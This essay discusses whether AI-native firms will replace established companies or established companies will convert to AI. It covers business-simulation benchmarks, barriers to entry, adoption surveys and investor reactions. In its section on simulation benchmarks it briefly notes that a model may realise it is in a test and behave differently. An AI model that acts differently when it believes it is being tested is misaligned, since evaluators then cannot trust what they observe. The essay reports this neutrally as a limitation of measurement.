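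GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* on 23 September 2026, with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 followed with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the results of successive leading models and found that the best score was rising by about $822 a month.

GPT-5.6 Sol finished the simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 with $9,619 on average, but earned nothing in either of Bottleneck Labs' real trials. The most important difference is probably that the simulation supplies the customers. Sales depend on the price, weather, season and day of the week, so a model that stocks popular goods at reasonable prices will sell them. It does not have to persuade strangers to visit a new website or prove its identity to an advertising company.

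AI models still struggle to run simulated businesses when the decisions are more complex. In a test called CEO-Bench, an AI agent writes programs to manage a fictional company's pricing, marketing and budget, using large and unreliable sets of business data. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than the $1 million the company starts with, and no model did as well as a simple program that followed fixed rules. Running an established company can therefore be too hard for current models, as can finding customers.

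Another drawback of simulations is that a model may realise it is in one and behave differently. Real trials avoid this problem, but nobody can repeat them under identical conditions. Andon Labs has started copying the current state of its real businesses into simulations so it can test several models from the same starting point.

### Founding a business and running one

MMM-Bench and the second Bottleneck Labs trial tested whether AI could found a business more than whether it could run one. The businesses started with no customers or reputation and had about three days to make a profit. Many human founders would also have lost money in that time. GPT-5.6 Sol began the July trial with an existing app, but one day was hardly enough time to build on it.

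Andon Market is a better test of running a business because Luna had to deal with staff, stock and customers for months. But it is only one shop, and a newer model might have done better. The memory failures there are more serious for an AI-run firm than a few days of unprofitable advertising, because a firm has to keep track of more promises, customers and rules as it grows.

If AI remains better at running a simple business than at finding customers for a new one, converting established companies to AI will have an advantage over replacing them with new AI-run firms. An established firm already has buyers, a bank account and a recognised name, so it could use AI to manage stock and answer emails without facing a new firm's hardest problems. An investor could also buy an existing company and put an AI in charge of it.

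But an AI-run business can fail cheaply, which partly makes up for a low success rate. The 15 businesses in MMM-Bench lost an average of $183 each, not counting computing costs. Fifteen failures are also too few to rule out occasional successes. If one in ten such businesses could make a profit, and their results were independent, all 15 would still fail about 21% of the time. An owner who started hundreds could close the failures within days and put more money into the few that found customers.

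## What slows a new AI firm

A new firm built on AI has no old organisation to change, but it still has to win customers, comply with the law and find someone to cover losses from its mistakes. Depending on the industry, it may also need private data, buildings, investors' money and a lot of computing power. Better AI would greatly shorten some of these delays but barely affect others.

### Winning customers

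Suppose a small company pays its bookkeeper $10,000 a year, and a new AI-native firm offers to do the same work for $8,000. Moving the records and explaining the business to the new firm would take $3,000 worth of staff time, so the company would need 18 months to break even. If AI could cut the switching cost to $500 by transferring and checking the records, the company would break even in three months.

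Customers often take longer to decide to switch than the switch itself takes. Since 2013, British banks have offered to move a customer's current account and all its regular payments within seven working days. Only about a million accounts a year move this way, in a country of more than 50 million adults. Many people probably see too little difference between banks to bother. Even if a new AI firm made switching easy, it would therefore need to offer a saving large enough for customers to notice.

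Customers also have to trust a firm with no history. Suppose they will accept a serious error in at most one set of monthly accounts in 1,000. A firm needs about 3,000 sets in a row without such an error to show with 95% confidence that it meets this standard. A bookkeeper with 30 clients would take over eight years to produce them, while an AI-native firm with 1,000 clients would take three months. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent, and copies of one AI system may all make the same mistake.

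Some errors also take years to discover. The US tax authority normally has three years to reopen a tax return, so a new firm must wait at least that long to learn whether its first returns were sound. It could gather evidence sooner by running its AI on old returns with known outcomes, or by working alongside a client's bookkeeper for a few months.

Large organisations take longer than small ones to buy from a new firm because their security, legal and finance departments must all approve it. Many American companies ask for an auditor's report on how the supplier protects data. The usual standard is SOC 2, and for its more demanding version, Type 2, the auditor typically examines three to twelve months of operation. AI could fill in the forms and collect the evidence in a day, but the supplier would still have to operate for those months. A new firm can avoid this delay at first by selling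 to small businesses, whose owners can decide on their own.

### Buyers with AI agents

Customers might switch suppliers more readily if AI agents did the work. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) examines how such agents could change markets. An agent could ask dozens of suppliers for quotes at once, negotiate with all of them and keep looking for a better offer after the purchase. People rarely do this because the likely saving isn't worth the time.

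Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to catch on first where people already pay intermediaries or where comparing suppliers takes a lot of effort, as in insurance, legal services and corporate purchasing. They also expect agents to ignore advertising that contains no useful information. This would help cheap, unknown new firms, such as the AI-run businesses in Andon Labs' trial that spent more on advertising than they earned.

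Agents will be more useful for some purchases than others. A person selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, so an agent needs to know little else. A buyer may care about schools, commuting, noise and kitchen layout, and may struggle to say how much each matters. Bookkeeping is more like selling a house, since most clients want accurate accounts, on time, at a low price.

Whether a customer's AI agent suggests a new firm depends largely on who controls the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which works for the customer on any website, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform's agent may be more convenient and have better data, but it can steer customers towards the platform's own products. If an accounting software company provided its clients' agents, those clients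 might never be shown a new bookkeeping firm. Platforms could also restrict outside agents' access.

When contacting people costs almost nothing, agents may also flood the market with messages. Employers already receive more applications when AI writes the cover letters, which makes good candidates harder to find. Good new suppliers could also become harder to find if thousands of AI firms bid for each contract. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with fees, limits and identity checks. Honest new firms could pay a fee more easily than they could establish a reputation.

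Large price differences between sellers remain, although many economists expected the internet to eliminate them by making it easier to search. Sellers can make their prices harder to compare, and may do so more cleverly once buyers have AI agents. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether agents will make buyers better off overall.

With easy switching, new firms would win customers faster but keep them for less time. An agent that moves a client to a new bookkeeper in March could move the client away again in June, perhaps because the old bookkeeper has cut its price. Investors might therefore be less willing to pay for rapid growth.

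### Licences, liability and insurance

The law reserves some work for people or firms with a licence. In the United States, anyone can keep a company's books, but only a licensed accountant can sign an audit. A doctor needs four years of medical school and at least three years of supervised training. A new firm can avoid that wait by hiring people who are already licensed.

The supply of licensed people may limit a new AI firm's growth. AI can track rule changes and complete applications, which would remove much of the cost of compliance. But if the law requires an accountant to review every audit file, the firm will still need more accountants as it grows.

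New firms can start in less regulated work. A tax firm could begin with bookkeeping, and a health company with advice on diet and sleep. This would give them customers and experience before they applied for a licence. It works less well if the law reserves the profitable work for licence holders.

Even where a new firm needs no licence, someone has to pay for its mistakes. Clients may insist that the firm has insurance, but insurers base their prices on past claims, and a new firm has no claims record. With tax work, the insurer may have to wait three years or more to see what claims arise from the first year's work.

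Insurers have another problem with firms that use the same AI for every client, because a single fault can affect all the clients at once. Suppose a firm has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of making a $50,000 claim. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing $500,000, and will rarely see more than 20. If the errors all come from a shared fault, there is instead a 1% chance per year of 1,000 claims, costing $50 million. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve and will charge a higher premium to cover it.

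AI firms could make themselves easier to insure by keeping a complete record of every decision, which few human professionals do. They could also limit the damage from errors by using two different models and sending cases where the models disagree to a person. An established firm that adopted the same AI would pose the same risk to its insurer, though it would have larger reserves and a longer relationship with that insurer.

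### Data, buildings, money and computing power

Some AI systems can practise at little expense, while others have to learn from real customers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give two examples in *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. AlphaZero became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because developers could not safely put large numbers of unreliable cars on the road.

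A company's most useful knowledge is often private or unwritten. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI may therefore have to learn separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation. A new firm can ask its customers for their own records. American patients, for example, can usually get a copy of their medical records within 30 days. But the firm cannot get the records of its established rivals' customers, which those rivals could use to train or test their systems. This matters less where a general-purpose model's training already covers most of what the job requires, as it may in routine bookkeeping.

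Buildings and equipment cause the longest delays in many trades. Construction of Stanford University's new 368-bed hospital began in 2013, and patients moved in at the end of 2019. AI might speed up design and permit applications, but builders would still have to construct the hospital. A new firm can often rent instead of building, or sell only the part of a service that needs no premises.

Startups typically raise enough money to last 18 to 24 months, then have to show investors some progress before they can raise more. AI reduces how much they need by cutting wage costs, and it lets owners test ideas cheaply. A firm that has to buy scanners or lorries gains less.

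A single new firm can rent computing power within minutes, but if AI firms expanded in many industries at once, they would compete for a limited supply of chips and electricity. The chipmaker TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there only in late 2024. AI could ease a shortage by making chips and models more efficient, though cheaper computing would also lead firms to use more of it. A shortage would slow both old and new firms, so it would delay diffusion without favouring conversion over replacement.

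### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity and computers did, even if its abilities continue to improve quickly. They separate four steps:

1. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, that can do more.
2. Innovation turns those methods into products that people and businesses can use.
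3. Adoption occurs when a person, team or firm decides to use a product.
4. Diffusion occurs as use spreads through society, which may require changes to organisations, habits and laws.

AI has its main economic effects at the last two steps, so a sudden advance at the first step does not produce an equally sudden change in the economy. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, the two computer scientists warned readers not to treat a disappointing new model as support for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it. They do not think AI could speed up diffusion by improving itself, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology.

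The need for safety slows all these steps in high-stakes work. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then a warning was of little use. Both new and established hospitals have good reason to test such tools slowly on real patients.

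People may also have access to a technology long before they use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering, less than 1% of users used them on a given day. Use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to a thinking model automatically. The low initial use supports the view that people change their habits slowly, but the later rise shows that a better product can sometimes make the change of habit unnecessary.

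New firms could have a similar effect. A restaurant owner who hires an AI-native bookkeeper does not have to learn to use AI, because the accounts arrive in much the same form as before. Only the bookkeeping firm needs new working methods, and it starts with them. Replacement therefore weakens the third step of the argument, in which an established firm would have to decide to adopt AI and retrain its staff. It does much less to reduce delays caused by laws, safety tests and unwritten knowledge.

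Another of their arguments applies to new firms as much as old ones. Earlier technologies have already sped up many parts of office work, so the remaining delays often come from elsewhere, such as a regulator or a court. In legal disputes, if AI helps both sides write more documents, each side may have more to read. A cheap new law firm could take many clients from its rivals without making cases shorter.

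In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with the researcher Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where they also announced STABL, a research organisation that will study what limits AI's effects on society. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in AI will.

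Kapoor and colleagues disagree both with people who think superintelligent AI will overcome every obstacle and with people who want to preserve institutions as they are. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so they ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently. They also criticise bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

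Their 2026 position implies that the pace of diffusion depends partly on political choices. If a state lets AI give legal advice, a delay that looked permanent could end the day the law takes effect. New firms would probably benefit first, since they could have a service ready to launch. Established firms have reason to defend rules that keep these rivals out, so reform may take longer than its benefits justify.

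Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. New AI firms are therefore likely to do best at first in work that is easy to check.

### Sectors where failing institutions survive

In *AI’s Effect on the US Economy Will Be Wildly Uneven* (Advisor Perspectives, 2024), the economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to spread unevenly because some organisations can do badly for decades without closing. A programming firm that does poor work soon loses its customers, but a large state university that teaches badly will probably still exist decades later, even if it loses some students. A charity can also survive, because donors may not learn of its failings for years and some will already have left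 it money in their wills.

Cowen therefore predicts that AI will quickly change industries in which firms can easily open and fail. He expects large parts of government, education, health care and the non-profit sector to face much less pressure. In May 2026 he estimated that these slow sectors make up 40 to 50% of the US economy (Lichtenberg 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*).

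The slow sectors may also grow in importance as AI succeeds elsewhere. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) attributes this to cost disease, the tendency of less productive sectors to take up a growing share of the economy. Suppose people spend $50 in fast sectors and $50 in slow ones. If AI halves prices in the fast sectors and people buy 20% more there, they spend $30 in the fast sectors and still spend $50 in the slow ones. The slow sectors' share of spending rises from 50% to 62.5%.

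Cowen expects AI to raise US growth from about 2% a year to 2.5%, which he calls "very much a guess". If half the economy keeps growing at 2%, the other half needs to grow at only 3% to reach that rate. Slow sectors alone therefore do not explain the small increase, since the forecast implies that AI will add just one percentage point a year even where firms can easily open and close.

Cowen gives several other reasons for expecting modest growth. Even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, regulators would still have to approve each drug. Energy may also run short. Some workers will resist AI, and people who work with a more capable AI may be unable to use its extra ability. An AI-run firm would largely avoid these problems with staff, so Cowen's case is weaker for it than for an AI-native firm that relies heavily on people.

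New firms can also enter a slow sector without driving its institutions out of business. Governments buy software and office services from private contractors, and a new contractor could win the work when the old contract ends. Private clinics and tutoring companies close much more easily than state hospitals and universities. An AI tutoring firm could take a university's students if they only wanted to learn, but many also want a degree that employers recognise. As long as the university controls the degree and receives public money, the new firm will mostly supplement it.

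### Bookkeeping and hospital care

The obstacles to entry are small in bookkeeping and large in hospital care:

| Obstacle | New bookkeeping firm | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Switching costs | Clients must move their records, most easily at the end of a financial year | New patients can choose freely, but doctors refer them and insurers limit the choice |
| Trust | Comparing the books with bank statements reveals many errors within a month | Results vary between patients, and some harm appears years later |
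| Purchasing | The owner of a small business can decide alone | The hospital must negotiate with insurers and public programmes |
| Licences | None for basic bookkeeping in the United States | The hospital and its clinical staff all need licences |
| Liability | Most mistakes cost money, which the firm can repay | Mistakes can injure or kill |
| Private data | Clients bring most of what the firm needs | Records are sensitive and often spread among several providers |
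| Physical assets | Almost none | Wards, operating theatres and scanners |
| Capital and computing | Computing may be one of the largest costs | Computing is a small part of a very large total |

An AI bookkeeping firm could open within weeks. It could serve small businesses first, check its AI against their past accounts and pay an accountant to handle unusual cases. Larger clients might follow after a year, once an auditor had examined its security. Its main difficulty would be persuading enough businesses to switch. Buyers' agents would help more than better bookkeeping would.

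Because entry is easy, the firm could not expect to keep high profits for long. Other new firms could buy the same AI, and established practices could cut their prices or adopt it too. Customers would benefit quickly whether new firms replaced the established practices or those practices converted to AI, but the first AI-native firm might not survive long enough to grow large.

A new hospital needs years to raise money, get permission and build. In many American states, it must first convince officials that the area needs another hospital. These steps can overlap, but even with perfect AI, construction would still take several years and nurses would still be in short supply.

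The new hospital might not be cheaper than an established one. If AI cut its running costs from $100 to $80 per unit of care but construction added $25, its total cost would be $105. Salter's rule implies that an established hospital with running costs of $100 could undercut it. The established hospital could also lower its running costs by buying AI for billing and scheduling.

An AI firm would do better to take over hospital work that doesn't require beds. It could transcribe doctors' notes or handle insurance claims for existing hospitals. It could also compete with them by offering video consultations for minor illnesses, if it employed licensed doctors. Established hospitals would still provide surgery and intensive care, and would adopt AI as fast as their staff, insurers and regulators allowed.

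## How new and established firms have fared with AI so far

By October 2026, about a quarter of American firms used AI in some of their work, but far fewer had reorganised around it. Very young firms were more likely than most to use it heavily. There is much less evidence that they were taking customers from established firms. Some established firms also had advantages that a new firm could not buy.

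### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026). By the logistic formula, this is a diffusion speed of about 0.5 a year, the same as in the slower hybrid corn example and five times the speed of steel minimills. But the corn and steel figures measure how much output came from the new technology, while the Census Bureau counts a firm that uses AI for one small job the same as one that uses it for everything.

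Older Census figures are much lower, partly because the Bureau used to ask a narrower question. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% in late 2025. The figure rose to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function in November 2025. On 19 October 2026, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question because of an executive order, so later answers may not be fully comparable either.

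Large firms use AI most, but the very smallest are not the furthest behind. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October:

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

New companies are usually small, so they may explain why firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more than those with five to nine. The U.S. Census Bureau publishes AI use by firm size, industry and place but not by firm age, so its figures cannot be used to test this explanation. AI use also varied widely by industry in early May 2026. It ranged from about 14% of firms in retail to 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees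 Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Large firms use AI more than small ones, so the firms that use it employ a disproportionate share of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a longer version of the Census survey, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025 and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Only about 10% of the businesses approached replied, but the sample still included some 117,000 firms.

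Other counts range from a fifth of firms to more than two thirds, mostly because researchers define use differently. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) gives the European Union's official figure. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues) uses a survey of about 6,000 firms in 12 countries and counts experiments as use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that pay for AI. Its figure apparently comes from customers of Ramp, which provides business payment cards, and these customers are unlikely to be typical of the whole economy.

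| Source | Place and date | What counts as use | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data | United States, early October 2026 | Any business function, past two weeks | 24.6% |
| FRED Blog | United States, September 2026 | Paying for an AI product or service | More than 50% |
| Eurostat | European Union, 2025 | Using AI technologies | 20% |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Euro area, December 2025 | Any use, including experiments | About 70% |
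| Ferrando and colleagues | Euro area, December 2025 | Use that the firm calls significant | 7% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Four countries, around the end of 2025 | Active use of AI | 69% |

### From trying AI to reorganising around it

In the euro area, only about one in ten firms that used AI described their use as significant. Firms with at least 250 employees were much more likely to use AI at all than the smallest firms (87% versus 60%), but the share reporting significant use was about 7 to 8% in every size group. Money and specialist staff may help a firm start using AI, but they do not seem to have helped large firms use it more deeply.

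American firms also tend to use AI for only a few purposes. The Census Bureau asked about 15 business functions, such as marketing, finance and customer service, and 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer. Two thirds used AI only to help people with their tasks. Bonney and colleagues found that 71% of the firms that had replaced some tasks with AI had replaced only a small number.

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Even these forecasts are far smaller than the changes Amodei predicts.

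In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had made no difference to their employment over the previous six months, while 2.3% said it had increased employment and 2.0% said it had reduced it. Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar for firms of different sizes and had hardly changed in two years.

These answers are good evidence that conversion had eliminated few jobs by then, but they cannot show whether replacement was happening. The Bureau asks each firm about the effect of AI on its own employment. If an accountancy practice loses a tenth of its clients to an AI-native rival and dismisses two people, its owner may well answer that AI had no effect, because the practice itself hardly uses it. The Bureau also gets no answers from practices that have closed.

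Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more functions and had invested more in changing their operations. After accounting for these two factors, they found no link between job cuts and using AI for individual tasks. Firms that used AI more broadly also performed better commercially, but this may be because successful firms have more money to spend on AI.

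### Young firms and old ones

New firms start paying for AI much sooner after they open than earlier ones did. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracks payments to AI services by 4.6 million small businesses with Chase accounts. Of the firms that started in 2025, 10% had paid for AI within six months, while those that started in 2019 took 77 months to reach that share.

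The difference looks much less impressive with calendar dates added. The last column below is an estimate, counting months from the middle of each starting year.

| Year firms started | Paid for AI in first month | Months until 10% had paid for AI | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.2% | 77 | December 2025 |
| 2020 | 1.7% | 62 | September 2025 |
| 2021 | 1.7% | 51 | October 2025 |
| 2022 | 1.5% | 37 | August 2025 |
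| 2023 | 1.6% | 23 | June 2025 |
| 2024 | 4.1% | 15 | October 2025 |
| 2025 | 6.5% | 6 | January 2026 |

All the groups reached 10% within about seven months of each other. Useful, cheap AI services became available to all of them at once, and the 2025 group was quick mainly because its firms opened after that. A small firm's age therefore made little difference to when it first bought AI. Most also bought little AI. Those that first paid for it in 2024 typically spent about $20 a month, roughly the price of one chatbot subscription.

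Age seems to matter more for heavy use. Ferrando and colleagues found that significant use was substantially more common among firms founded around or after late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, than among middle-aged firms. They suggest newer firms may have built AI into their business from the start. This would fit Crouzet and colleagues' finding that old firms struggle most when a technology changes the style of work.

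But young firms that use AI heavily may not be undercutting older ones. Among firms of all ages, those with significant AI use expected their own prices to rise over the next year by about 0.85 percentage points more than non-users did. A firm using lower costs to win a market would normally raise prices less. Some may be offering better products or services, or passing on what they spent on AI.

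### Startups built around AI

AI-native startups appear to need fewer people. In *AI-native companies are testing a leaner model of scale*, Teo (2026) describes research on more than 2,900 startups, which found that AI-native ones tended to have smaller workforces and fewer management layers. Teo, who runs an AI-based luxury shopping business, also cites a Forbes analysis in which some AI-native firms earned significantly more revenue per employee than older listed software companies.

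A firm may have a small staff because AI does much of the work or because there is little work to do. Revenue per employee is a better guide, but comparisons of it are badly skewed by selection bias, meaning that the firms compared are not typical of the group they are supposed to represent.

Suppose 100 AI-native startups open with ten employees each. Two years later, 90 have closed and the other ten each earn $5 million a year. The survivors earn $500,000 per employee, well above an established competitor's $300,000. But the 100 startups together now earn $50 million, or $50,000 for each of the 1,000 jobs they created. Looking only at the survivors would therefore overstate how well the startups did as a group.

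Firms that choose to use AI also differ from others in ways that might help them grow faster even without it. *A.I. Adoption in America* (2024) found that early AI use was more common in startups that had venture capital, had recently introduced new products or processes, and were aiming for growth.

Revenue per employee also leaves out what a firm pays for computing. Suppose an AI-native firm has ten employees, earns $4 million a year and pays $2 million for AI models. A rival using older methods has 20 employees, earns $6 million and spends $500,000 on bought-in services. The AI-native firm has more revenue per employee ($400,000 against $300,000), but after these costs it has less per employee left for wages and profits ($200,000 against $275,000).

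Investors' money can hide such a weakness, because a startup with plenty of capital can sell below cost and report fast revenue growth, at least until its investors want a profit. American startups raised $144.9 billion from venture investors in the second quarter of 2026, and AI companies were prominent among the largest deals.

To measure replacement fairly, researchers would have to follow every new firm in an industry from its founding, including those that closed, and work out what share of sales the AI-native ones took from established firms. Having fewer staff lowers a firm's costs, but it does not show that customers have switched to it. In its analysis of AI and competition, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects AI to let small teams do work that used to need large, highly skilled workforces, making knowledge-based industries easier to enter. But it warns that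 smaller firms may still lack the data, the computing power or the ability to fit AI into their operations.

### Cheaper software still needs users

Software should be one of the easiest industries for new firms to enter with AI, because programmers adopted it early and a finished program costs almost nothing to copy. But cheaper programming helps a new firm win customers only if the extra code becomes finished products that people use.

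If AI lets programmers write three times as much code but the number of software releases rises by only 30%, each release involves more than twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra work may go into better programs. The small rise in releases could also reflect Amdahl's law, because people still need time to decide what to build, test it and approve it.

The extra releases may also compete for the same users. If total downloads stay the same while releases rise by 30%, the average release gets 23% fewer downloads.

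New programs could take half the users of the old ones without changing total downloads, so flat downloads would not rule out replacement. But if total demand does not grow, an entrant has to take customers from competitors, whose costs may also have fallen.

### Why large firms may gain first

AI could help large firms at first and smaller ones later. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a draft paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, built a model of how this could happen:

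1. A firm must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. At first only large firms sell enough to make this worthwhile.
2. AI becomes cheaper or better. The large firms already using it cut their costs further and take business from smaller rivals.
3. As AI improves further, smaller firms find that it is worth the fixed cost. They cut their costs too and win business back.

Suppose one large firm has 60% of a market and ten small firms have 4% each. The large firm adopts AI and raises its share to 70%, which leaves the small firms with 3% each. Later, five of the small firms adopt AI and grow to 7% each. The other five shrink to 2% each, and the large firm falls to 55%.

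In Firooz and colleagues' model, large firms' gains peak when about 15% of firms use AI. They put American adoption at about 18%, so they expect further adoption to make industries less concentrated. The pattern holds even if firms can improve AI with their own data, which might seem to give large firms a lasting advantage.

The evidence supports the first half of this story better than the second. Firooz and colleagues measured AI adoption by job advertisements that asked for AI skills, and compared it with the sales of listed companies. Between 2010 and 2018, the largest firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more in industries where AI hiring rose by one standard deviation more. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was 0.1 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the link between AI and concentration had disappeared but not yet reversed.

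The model also describes firms adopting AI more than firms being replaced. By the "entry" of smaller firms, Firooz and colleagues mean that existing firms start to use AI. The number of firms producing goods is fixed, so none opens or closes. A fall in the fixed cost would probably help new firms for the same reason it helps small ones. Similarly, in Hornbeck and colleagues' simulations, a technology that is cheap to install spreads quickly.

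In the model, when AI becomes cheaper, firms that use it pass only part of the saving on to customers, so the average gap between price and cost widens. That would give an AI-native entrant more room to offer a lower price.

### What investors feared in early 2026

In February 2026, investors briefly sold shares in companies they thought AI might put out of business. The Star's *Wall Street sees AI’s ‘creative destruction’ coming for entire companies* reports that IBM's shares had their worst fall in 25 years. Anthropic had announced that its AI could modernise programs written in Cobol, a 1950s programming language that many banks still use on IBM computers. IBM's shares lost 13% in a day, or more than $30 billion, according to the essay *Enterprise v2*. The shares soon recovered most of the loss.

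Investors worried that switching costs would fall. Banks have kept their Cobol systems partly because rewriting them is slow, expensive and risky. If AI could do most of the rewriting, those customers would find it easier to leave IBM, whether for a new firm or an established one.

A fall of 13% does not imply that investors expected IBM to be replaced soon. Suppose a company earns a steady profit, and investors value each future year's profit at 8% a year less than the year before it, roughly speaking, because they have to wait for it. More exactly, profits after year T make up this share of the company's value:

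1/1.08^T

If investors became certain that all profits would end after five years, the shares should fall by 68%, or by 46% if the profits were to end after ten. A 13% fall would fit an expectation that profits will end in about 26 years. It would equally fit a 19% chance that profits would end after five years, with no change otherwise, so the price alone does not show which of these investors expect.

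The wider stock market also recovered from a short, sharp fall caused by a research note in which Citrini, a little-known firm, described a scenario of mass white-collar layoffs in 2028. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was still about two thirds higher than when ChatGPT appeared, though much of that gain came from AI companies and their suppliers.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, expects the threat to spread eventually to any firm whose main advantage is human expertise that AI can copy. He lists back-office services, customer support, legal and financial analysis, and coding among the businesses at risk. Simon Johnson of MIT considers some boom and bust within an industry normal, but worries that the losses could reach lenders.

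Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Prices do not show how many customers a company has lost, and the two measures can diverge for years. A company with long contracts might keep reporting rising revenue well after its customers have decided to leave.

### How established firms respond

Most established firms start by buying AI services and adding them to what they already have, which can include records that a new firm cannot buy. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, describes how the accounting and consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP. KPMG connected it to records of past projects that moved clients' software from one system to another, including 200,000 pages of internal documents. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day.

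KPMG's competitors can buy the same assistant, but not KPMG's records. Castellacci calls this kind of use co-invention, meaning that a firm finds a new use for technology somebody else developed. Co-invention requires a firm to know the work and be able to reorganise it, so an established firm with good records but slow committees may know the work and still be unable to reorganise it.

Many firms have been slow to adopt AI partly because they do not know what their competitors are doing. About 80% of euro area firms underestimated how many similar firms had adopted AI, and the average underestimate across all firms was about 18 percentage points. When researchers in a randomised trial told some firms how much their domestic competitors had already invested in AI, those firms raised their planned AI investment rates by nearly 2 percentage points.

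This is unusually direct evidence that competition speeds up conversion. A successful AI-native rival could have a similar effect, since established firms would learn about it from the customers they lost. They may also be able to pay for a response, since euro-area firms that use AI mostly finance it from their own funds, which new firms rarely have.

Established firms still face internal obstacles to using AI. Firms that use little or no AI most often blame a lack of AI skills, followed by concerns about data, privacy and ethics, and the difficulty of connecting AI to their existing systems. A few have tried to remove such obstacles quickly. The payments company Block cut about 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, argued that AI could now do the work of passing information through a hierarchy. Block's shares rose by more than 15% over the next few days, though it was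 too early for investors to know whether the company could work well with so many fewer people.

An established firm could instead build a new firm alongside the old one, as *Enterprise v2* proposes. Rewriting software from scratch has often failed. Netscape spent years rewriting its web browser in the late 1990s and produced an unfinished product. Microsoft had up to 100 developers working on a new operating system, Midori, and abandoned it after 12 years. But in 2012 the software company Basecamp launched a rewritten version of its product alongside the old one, and twice as many new customers signed up.

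The essay attributes the successes to running the old and new versions at once, and argues that AI could make this affordable for a whole company. Suppose a bank has 10,000 employees and its costs are proportional to its staff. Running a second bank with 5,000 employees would add 50% to its costs, but one with 300 would add 3%. The bank could then move customers to the new one gradually and close the old business when few were left.

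These examples are all software products, which are much easier to run in parallel than banks. The new bank would need its own systems and licences, and Crouzet and colleagues' model suggests that it should share as few functions as possible with its parent. The old bank's managers would also have to accept that the new one was meant to take their customers. If they did, the bank would in effect replace itself and keep the profits that would otherwise go to an outside entrant.

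A firm that cannot rebuild itself may be worth more to a buyer who can rebuild it. Suppose a small company has annual revenue of $600,000 and costs of $450,000, and is for sale at $1 million. At $150,000 a year, its profit would cover the purchase price in almost seven years. If a buyer could use AI to cut annual costs by $200,000, profit would rise to $350,000 and cover the price in under three years. That buyer could offer more than an ordinary purchaser, which would give the seller a share of the gain.

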